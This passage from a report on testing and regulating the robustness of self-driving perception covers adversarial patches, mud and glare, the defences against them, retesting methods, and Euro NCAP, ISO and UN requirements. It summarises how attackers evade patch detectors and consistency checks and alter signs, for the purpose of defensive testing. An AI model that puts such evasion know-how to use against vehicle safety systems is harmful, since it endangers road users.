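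The guarantee covers one square patch that takes up 2.4% of the picture, or about 12 centimetres across on a 75-centimetre sign that fills the picture. It does not cover two stickers on opposite sides of the sign or a ring around the edge. The defence also raised the share of clean signs misread from 0.8% to 6.3%, and the software may have to run the network hundreds of times for each picture.

### Finding the patch and covering it

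Other defences look for a suspicious patch and blank it out before the picture reaches the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using pictures of people carrying patches. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7 out of 100. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each raised it to about 76.

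PAD took about 30 seconds to process each picture, and a car at 72 km/h travels 600 metres in that time. In tests with photographs of printed patches, PAD also tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them from the picture. In a car, a repair like this could hide a pedestrian even when nobody had tried to disguise them.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet. A tester should therefore count how many people the detector finds after the repair, because a tester who counts the patches found can choose the wrong defence.

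A simpler defense is to clean every picture without looking for a patch, for example by compressing it or smoothing out isolated pixels. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) reports that three such methods recovered 54 to 81% of the detections lost to computed pixel noise. They recovered only 19 to 36% of those lost to realistic changes in the scene, which contain no unusual pixels to remove. Cleaning is therefore a poor defense against most of the physical manipulations that a track tester would use.

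### Checking against motion, maps and other sensors

A consistency check leaves the detector unchanged and compares its output with other evidence. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement fits its label. If a patch makes the detector label a car as a person, the object still moves like a car. PercepGuard detected 96% of attacks in real-world experiments with displayed and projected patches. On recorded and simulated data, it detected 99% of attacks designed to evade it, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

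PercepGuard did far worse against a different kind of attack. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts the boxes around objects. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes because the small shifts didn't create the mismatch between an object's label and its movement that PercepGuard was built to detect.

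*VOGUES* describes a check on an object's parts. If the detector reports a person, separate software should find a body whose limbs move plausibly. The check detected 96.78% of attacks with 3.29% false alarms, and attackers who tried to evade it needed changes 30 times stronger. These are among the better published results, but they come from the developers' own tests. *FlyTrap* (2025), about drones that follow a target by camera, describes patterns computed to fool a tracker, a detector and a body-pose estimator together. Because the outputs of all three agreed, the attack could bypass various consistency checks.

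Two newer proposals compare different outputs. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a detector's boxes with the outlines that a second network draws, and *AD²* compares overlapping cameras and successive frames. Comparing frames works best against errors that flicker. The vehicle camouflage in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) instead causes errors that change smoothly with the viewing angle, so the false movement looks natural from frame to frame. In a simulation, this camouflage caused needless braking.

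Keeping a record of earlier detections helps against attacks that hide objects. *ControlLoc* (2024) reports that an attack on the detector alone must have a 98% success rate over 60 consecutive frames, but its own patch avoids this requirement by misleading the tracker as well.

A stored map helps against altered signs and false lane lines. A car whose map listed a 35 mph limit could have rejected the 85 mph reading in McAfee's test. But *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* points out that such maps need a lot of manual annotation. Roadworks also make maps inaccurate, so the software needs a rule for when a temporary sign overrides the map. A map that the car builds from its own cameras is cheaper but gives no independent check on what they see.

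Adding a sensor that can trigger the brakes on its own is usually the most expensive repair, because the maker can't add a radar to existing cars through a software update. It also doesn't stop every attack. Gupta and Passerone describe one that adds false lidar data consistent with the camera's picture. Its developers tried it on five models that combine the two sensors. Comparing two cameras' images may not be enough either, since Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective against their stereo-depth attack.

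### Changing the camera, cleaning the glass, slowing and stopping

Changes to the camera, such as adding an infrared filter or a global shutter, mainly help against attacks that use light. Software can also set the exposure from the road ahead rather than the whole picture, so that a roadside lamp no longer darkens a pedestrian in the image. Brighter areas may then saturate, though, and a traffic light against a bright sky could disappear. None of these changes would stop a printed sticker from working.

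In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA says that wipers may clear general rain and that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. In AAA's tests, however, the RAV4 hit the dummy while its wipers were running, which is a reason for caution about relying on wipers.

Washers and wipers can remove mud and insects, but not scratches or a film stuck to the glass. To test a cleaning system, the taxi company has to put mud directly on the windscreen, because the wipers don't touch its mud plates. It then has to photograph the contrast chart before cleaning and after each wipe. The first wipe may smear the mud and briefly make the picture worse, so the company should do some braking runs during cleaning.

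Slowing down helps whenever the car detects obstacles late, whatever the cause. The car in the earlier example was travelling at 72 km/h when it detected an obstacle 25 metres away, and it hit the obstacle. At 55 km/h it would have stopped in time. A lower speed also gives the driver more time to correct the steering if the car follows a false lane line. Slowing down doesn't help if the car never detects the obstacle, and the car has to recognise that its detection range has fallen before it can slow down. On a fast road, slowing down also increases the risk of being hit from behind.

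Switching the function off makes sense when the car can no longer perceive the road well enough to drive and somebody is ready to take over. A driverless car has to find a safe place to stop instead. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that both crashes involved Teslas standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped, so outsiders can't tell whether impaired vision contributed.

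### Retesting with fresh variants and an informed attacker

If the taxi company's patterned cover makes the car hit the dummy, the maker might add photographs of that cover to the network's training data. Repeated runs with the same cover and no collision would then show only that the network handles that pattern, and an attacker could compute a different one.

Zheng and colleagues measured this problem by retraining three patch-finding defences on a large set of patches and testing them on two designs that weren't in the set. One of the defences, Ad-YOLO, treats patches as an extra category of object to detect (*Adversarial YOLO*, 2021). The table gives the average precision in detecting people.

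| Defence | Five designs in the set, after retraining | Cloak design, before and after | T-shirt design, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-YOLO | 74 | 18, 22 | 8, 38 |
| SAC | 74 | 4, 71 | 34, 64 |
| NAPGuard | 86 | 52, 73 | 50, 71 |

Tests with the cloak design showed that retraining had repaired SAC far more thoroughly than Ad-YOLO. A tester who used only designs from the set would have rated the two as equally good.

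A retest should start with the original failure and then move to variants that the maker's engineers haven't seen. For a patterned cover, the variants could be patterns computed on other stand-in models, in other sizes and positions. For mud, they could be new plates with lumps of a different size, or road salt.

The worst case for the old software may not be the worst for the new version, so simulation can help by finding variants. Leonhard and colleagues' program searches combinations of road, image effect and severity for those most likely to cause a failure. It can also apply an effect only to the parts of the picture that the network relies on most.

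The hardest retest is against an attacker who knows about the repair. *Fight Fire with Fire* assumes that the attacker has the code and data of both the detector and the defence. Such an attacker can compute a patch by minimising a total that includes a penalty for setting off the defence.

Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks could get past many defences. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can evade it with a smoother pattern. Zmask and Jedi held up well because they look for features that a patch needs to work, so removing those features also weakens the attack. PAD also held up well, but partly because its complexity makes it hard to calculate which changes to the patch would help. This is less reassuring, because an attacker may still find those changes by trial and error.

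With Saxena and colleagues' defence, a network correctly read 85.7% of signs with computed patches, but they had designed those patches against the undefended network. A patch designed against the defence might reduce accuracy further. The defence guarantees only that accuracy on those test signs can't fall below 60.0% for any single patch of the permitted size, so 60.0% is the safer figure to plan with.

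An outside tester usually has no access to the code, but can ask the maker what kind of repair it made and choose manipulations that this kind of repair is likely to miss.

### When the repaired part is only one link

The retest should cover the whole system, including any people who help the car. In November 2025 Waymo assured Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, that it had updated its software to stop its driverless cars from passing stopped school buses. In a later letter, the district counted five violations after that assurance. In December Waymo told NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles.

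On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the American accident investigator. The car sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. The car might well have passed a retest that covered only its perception.

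Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since its software update. That may be true, because a repair can make a failure rarer without eliminating it. Outsiders would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update to judge the improvement.

Waymo also had repeated trouble with closed roads. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 cars after its vehicles drove into motorway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past ramp closure signs.

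*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, because cars had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls show why a retest needs several kinds of closure. They don't prove that the June repair failed, since a closed lane can look very different from a closed ramp.

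### Measuring the side effects

Engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. To find regressions, the tester has to repeat the clear-condition runs with the new software, and ten runs are rarely enough. The defended network in Saxena and colleagues' study misread 6.3% of clean signs. A car with that error rate would have a 52% chance of completing ten runs without an error.

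Needless braking is even harder to measure on a track. If a consistency check wrongly flagged 5% of genuine objects and the car passed 200 objects an hour, the check would raise ten false alarms an hour, which would be intolerable if each one triggered the brakes. The maker can look for needless braking with little effort by running the old and new software on the same recorded drives and listing every moment when only the new version brakes. The maker should then test the most worrying cases on the track.

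The tester should also count handovers, because a repair can replace collisions with handovers. Suppose the old software hit the dummy in seven of ten runs with heavy mud, and the new version warns the driver and hands over in all ten. That is an improvement, but if the new version also hands over in three of ten runs with the light dirt of an ordinary February day, drivers will lose the function for much of the winter.

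### What to put in a finding report

A finding report should let the maker reproduce the failure and let both sides agree on when it is fixed. NHTSA's questions to Tesla about each crash are a useful checklist. They cover the software and firmware versions, the updates the car had received, the number and type of visibility alerts, the time from the last alert to the crash, and the speed at impact. The agency also asked for logs and video. The example below, with invented figures, shows what the taxi company's report might look like.

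| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Car model, camera hardware and software version; no updates during the test |
| Conditions | 40 km/h towards a stationary dummy car; dry road, 20,000 lux; heavy mud plate that passes 45% of the light |
| Baseline | Bare plate: no collisions in 10 runs |
| Success count | Mud plate: 7 collisions in 10 runs over five days |
| Driving consequence | In the collisions, braking began about 6 metres from the dummy, compared with 12 for the bare plate; typical impact speed 23 km/h |
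| Warning | None in any run |
| Severity | High, because winter driving can produce this much dirt and the driver gets no warning |
| Counts as repaired | No collisions in 59 runs with new mud plates, and no more misses, needless braking or handovers in clear conditions than before |

The severity rating should reflect how the failure affects driving and how easily the condition arises, as well as how many runs produced the failure. A sticker that puts the wrong speed limit on the display in every run may matter less than mud that causes a collision in one run out of ten.

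In the last row, seven collisions in ten runs mean that the true failure rate before the repair was at least 39%, with 95% confidence. If the repair had done nothing, the probability of ten runs without a collision would be less than 1%. Ten clean runs are therefore enough to show that the repair had some effect, but showing a failure rate below 5% takes at least 59 clean runs.

Before the repair begins, the tester and the maker should agree on the number and on how to score runs in which the car warns the driver and switches the function off.

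## What rating bodies, standards and regulators ask for

A carmaker can ignore a penetration test's findings unless a customer, a safety rating or a law gives it a reason to act. Euro NCAP's star ratings are voluntary, but buyers see them. Engineers follow ISO standards mainly because customers and authorities expect them to. UN regulations and national laws can keep a car off the market. None of these ratings, standards or laws appears to require a test with a manipulated sign or a false lane line, although several cover ordinary conditions that cause similar errors.

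### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

In January 2026 Euro NCAP added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests. A layer is a realistic change to a standard scenario, such as darkness or a pedestrian who walks slightly faster. Palao and colleagues explain that carmakers can tune a system to do well at the exact test points, even though small changes to the scenario still make it perform much worse.

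The layers make up only about 10% of the score for frontal collisions. The standard tests make up about 80%, and harder speeds and impact positions make up the other 10%. The layers that apply to a scenario share its layer points equally, so if there are ten, each one, such as low sun, is worth about 1% of the score. A car that earns less than half the standard points in a scenario gets no layer points for that scenario.

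The table shows what evidence each layer needs under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026).

| Change to the standard test | Main evidence | Track test |
|---|---|---|
| Target's speed, braking, starting position or heading; a person steering instead of a robot | Carmaker's prediction or system data | Yes, one random change per scenario |
| Different type of target, such as a van or electric scooter | Road data | No |
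| Target with a different colour, shape or accessories | Road data | No |
| Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture | Road data | No |
| Low sun | Road data | No |
| Darkness (1 lux) | Road data | Only if Euro NCAP asks |
| Headlamp glare | Road data | Only if Euro NCAP asks |
| Background clutter | Road data | Only if Euro NCAP asks |
| Different objects partly hiding the target | Road data | Only if Euro NCAP asks |

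Euro NCAP therefore relies on the carmaker's own recordings for the conditions that a penetration tester would most like to see on a track, such as dirt and low sun. Its *Field Data Template* (2026) requires at least three video clips, each 3 to 5 seconds long, for every layer and type of road user. Rain, fog, dirt and ice share one layer, so nine seconds of video can be enough to support a claim that the car detects pedestrians in bad weather, although three clips can hardly cover all four conditions.

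The template also has spaces for the distance driven, the detection rate and the rate of needless braking. A carmaker may leave out figures it considers commercially sensitive, and Euro NCAP sets no minimum for any of them. Euro NCAP aims to judge whether the carmaker made a reasonable effort to check the system. It accepts some loss of performance if the carmaker can explain the loss and the function doesn't become completely unavailable.

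The carmaker picks the clips, so they show that the car can detect a pedestrian in rain but not how often it fails. Using road data is reasonable for rain and fog, which are hard to reproduce at test sites. It is harder to justify for dirt, because a laboratory could put the same graded mud plates in front of every car's camera.

Even in a track test in darkness, a car can have a serious collision and pass. It passes if its result falls in any colour band except red. When a car approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h, the result is red only if the impact speed is above 30 km/h. A car that stops in daylight but hits the motorcycle at 28 km/h in the dark would still pass. The taxi company has a much stricter rule, which counts any contact as a failure.

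Euro NCAP also gives some attention to needless braking. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test, the carmaker must show that the system rarely brakes without cause on real roads. Euro NCAP may check this with scenarios in which the car should not brake.

### What the layers did to sensors and cars

*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a 2026 conference paper, compares a camera and a radar in standard tests, with and without the layers that a track can reproduce. In darkness, the camera detected the target much less often and made larger errors in its distance and speed. When the target vehicle stood at an angle, the camera detected it less often beyond 100 metres and misjudged its distance at closer range. The radar's performance hardly changed, apart from a larger sideways error with the angled target. When a car crossed from the side, neither sensor usually detected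 it early enough for the engineers to measure a layer's effect.

The engineers concluded that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by tuning their control software, without buying better sensors. That is hard to reconcile with the camera's results in the dark, unless the radar makes up for them. Their conclusion also doesn't account for weather, sun glare and changes in appearance, which they didn't test but expected to have a significant effect.

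They had a good reason for not changing the target's appearance. Developers train sensors to recognise real people and vehicles, and a standard dummy resembles them closely enough to work, but a dummy in different clothes may not. The taxi company faces the same problem with its patterned cover, because a collision might only mean that the covered dummy no longer resembles a car. Testing a plain cover of the same size helps to show whether the pattern itself caused the collision.

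Palao and colleagues also report early trials with four complete cars. Changes to how the target moved generally impaired performance more than changes to what the car saw. But some cars braked much less effectively when the testers added a parked car or a few traffic cones, or partly hid the pedestrian. One variation combined cones with misleading road markings, which was the closest these trials came to a manipulated lane line. Euro NCAP did not adopt every variation from the trials, and its 2026 list of layers doesn't mention misleading markings.

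The lane-marking layer in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026) covers genuine lines of different colours, widths, types and curvature. From 2026, Euro NCAP also checks on real roads whether cars report the speed limit correctly, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026). This is a useful test of ordinary performance, but a car that reads every unaltered sign correctly could still misread one with tape on it.

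### Covering a sensor on purpose

Euro NCAP interferes with sensors in its separate grading of driver assistance. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026) requires the laboratory to cover each sensor in turn before the car starts, while it is moving with the assistance off, and while the assistance is driving. The laboratory repeats the test with half the view of each camera and lidar covered.

If the laboratory covers a sensor while the assistance is on, the car earns most of the points by switching the assistance off within two minutes and the rest by displaying a warning within five. A carmaker can instead declare that the car works just as well without that sensor, which the laboratory then checks with a braking or steering test.

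Of these schemes' tests, this one is closest to a penetration test of degradation detection, and an outside tester could easily copy it. But the time limits are generous. A car at 72 km/h travels 2.4 kilometres in two minutes, and in the earlier example with a stationary obstacle, two extra seconds were enough to cause a collision. The test also uses material that blocks the signal, so it doesn't show whether the car would recognise haze or glare.

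### Three ISO standards and a missed stop sign

ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that can arise when nothing in the car is broken. An engineer working to it looks for conditions that could make the car miss a stop sign, such as a low sun over a wet road, and then improves the system or restricts where it operates. This approach suits mud, glare and worn paint. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so an engineer who considers a sign covered by snow might still leave out one that a vandal had covered with stickers.

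Under ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the standard for cybersecurity engineering, engineers assess who might deliberately cause a perception error, how feasible that would be and how much harm it could do. They can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. Altering a digit on a road sign with tape would rate as much more feasible than using a computed pattern. But the standard concerns a car's electronic systems, and a team that starts by listing computers and data connections may overlook road signs as a way to attack them.

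ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Engineers using it assess whether there is good evidence that the neural network is safe enough for its task, including whether the training images showed enough wet evenings and how the carmaker will find new errors after sale. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard and may later revise or replace.

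None of the three contains a list of road scenes that every car must pass. If a carmaker says it follows ISO/SAE 21434, whoever judges its test programme should ask for the list of threats and check whether it includes altered signs, false lane lines and lamps aimed at the camera.

### UN regulations in late 2026

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to assess the cybersecurity risks to each type of vehicle and test the protections against them before an authority approves the vehicle. An annex lists threats, mostly to software and data connections. One entry covers manipulating the information that a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet near a gearbox sensor. An authority might apply this entry to a lamp aimed at a camera, or even to a sticker on a sign, but it mentions neither.

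According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, an approval authority must share its cybersecurity information with the other authorities at least 14 days before granting its first approval, and they can comment on its methods or question them. In April 2026 the UN's cybersecurity group planned to discuss amendments to the regulation, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that these concerned approval authorities and vehicles built in several stages.

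Three other regulations cover functions in this field. Regulation 152 deals with automatic emergency braking, Regulation 171 with steering and speed control under a driver's supervision, and Regulation 157 with Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. All three were on the Council of the EU's list of rules that the UN might amend in June 2026. Regulation 157 requires degradation detection, meaning the car has to recognise conditions that shorten its sensors' range and respond, for example by slowing down or handing control to the driver. Otherwise, Palao and colleagues consider robustness largely outside the scope of regulation, which mostly sets minimum performance in fixed tests.

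The newest rules cover systems that do all the driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted them on 24 June and that they take effect in January 2027. They consist of a UN Regulation, under which authorities approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, which also involves countries outside that approval system, such as the United States and China.

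The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

Under both parts, the carmaker must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold. The January draft required a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). A careful driver would still stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so an authority could reasonably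 ask for evidence that the car would too.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after sale among the requirements, but it does not list a test with manipulated signs. Guidance on what evidence authorities should expect was still in draft in spring 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives September as the date for the next version. The guidance would be an obvious place to mention altered signs and markings, because it can be more specific than the regulation.

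### Before sale or after a crash

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of car before the carmaker can sell it. EU law incorporates UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025). The authority can ask for more evidence while the design is unfinished, when fixing a flaw is cheapest. However, a car can pass every required test and still have a weakness that those tests don't cover.

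In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and can sell them without waiting for approval. NHTSA tests some cars later, investigates possible defects and can order a recall. A defect doesn't have to violate a specific standard, so the agency could investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving over its performance in poor visibility without needing a rule on fog or glare. The drawback is that the evidence often comes from crashes.

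An outside tester in the United States can petition NHTSA to open a defect investigation. The petition would probably be stronger if it showed a repeatable failure caused by ordinary mud rather than by an adversarial sticker, because the carmaker could blame the sticker on a vandal. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance covers altered signs, but carmakers don't have to follow it.

China is preparing its own compulsory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that it will set more detailed technical requirements than the global rules. 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that drafting was complete by late June and the standard was going through approval. Its standardised test scenarios could make results easier to compare than safety cases that each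 carmaker designs for itself. Neither report mentions manipulated signs. China's compulsory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, has applied to new models since January 2026.

### Should a manipulated sign decide whether a car passes?

The first argument for a compulsory test is that an altered sign may mislead every passing car that runs the same software. Hamon and Junklewitz note that their risk assessment would change substantially if someone could attack a whole fleet. Nobody can tell from crash records how dangerous an attack method is before someone uses it. A compulsory test would also put pressure on carmakers, and McAfee's experience with Tesla and Mobileye suggests that they need that pressure.

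Those who would put common degradations first can cite crashes that have already happened in fog and low sun with driver assistance on. Drivers meet these conditions every year. Euro NCAP chose its layers partly for their relevance to real crashes. By contrast, in 2023 Hamon and Junklewitz found no solid evidence about why anyone would attack traffic signs or whether it would be worth the effort. They also found no standard software for making printed attacks and no established way to evaluate them, though the tools have probably improved since then.

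Carmakers could also easily defeat a fixed test by training their networks on the published sticker. Secret stickers would avoid this but could make the ratings unfair, because a pattern may happen to fool one car's detector and not another's. Most of the attacks in the study of four production cars had no effect, so most of those cars would have passed without showing that they could resist a better attack.

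These objections are strong for computed patterns but much weaker for crude manipulations. Tape on a digit, a half-covered sign and a leftover line from roadworks are cheap and easy to reproduce, and similar things happen without an attacker. Such manipulations could become pass-or-fail test items alongside dirt and glare. For computed patterns, it makes more sense to require carmakers to commission penetration tests with new variants and include the results, both failures and successes, in the safety case.

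Adding a test with a speed limit sign altered by tape would add little to the cost of a rating. Showing that a car misreads the sign less than 5% of the time takes 59 runs without a misreading, which a laboratory could complete in about three hours at three minutes a run.
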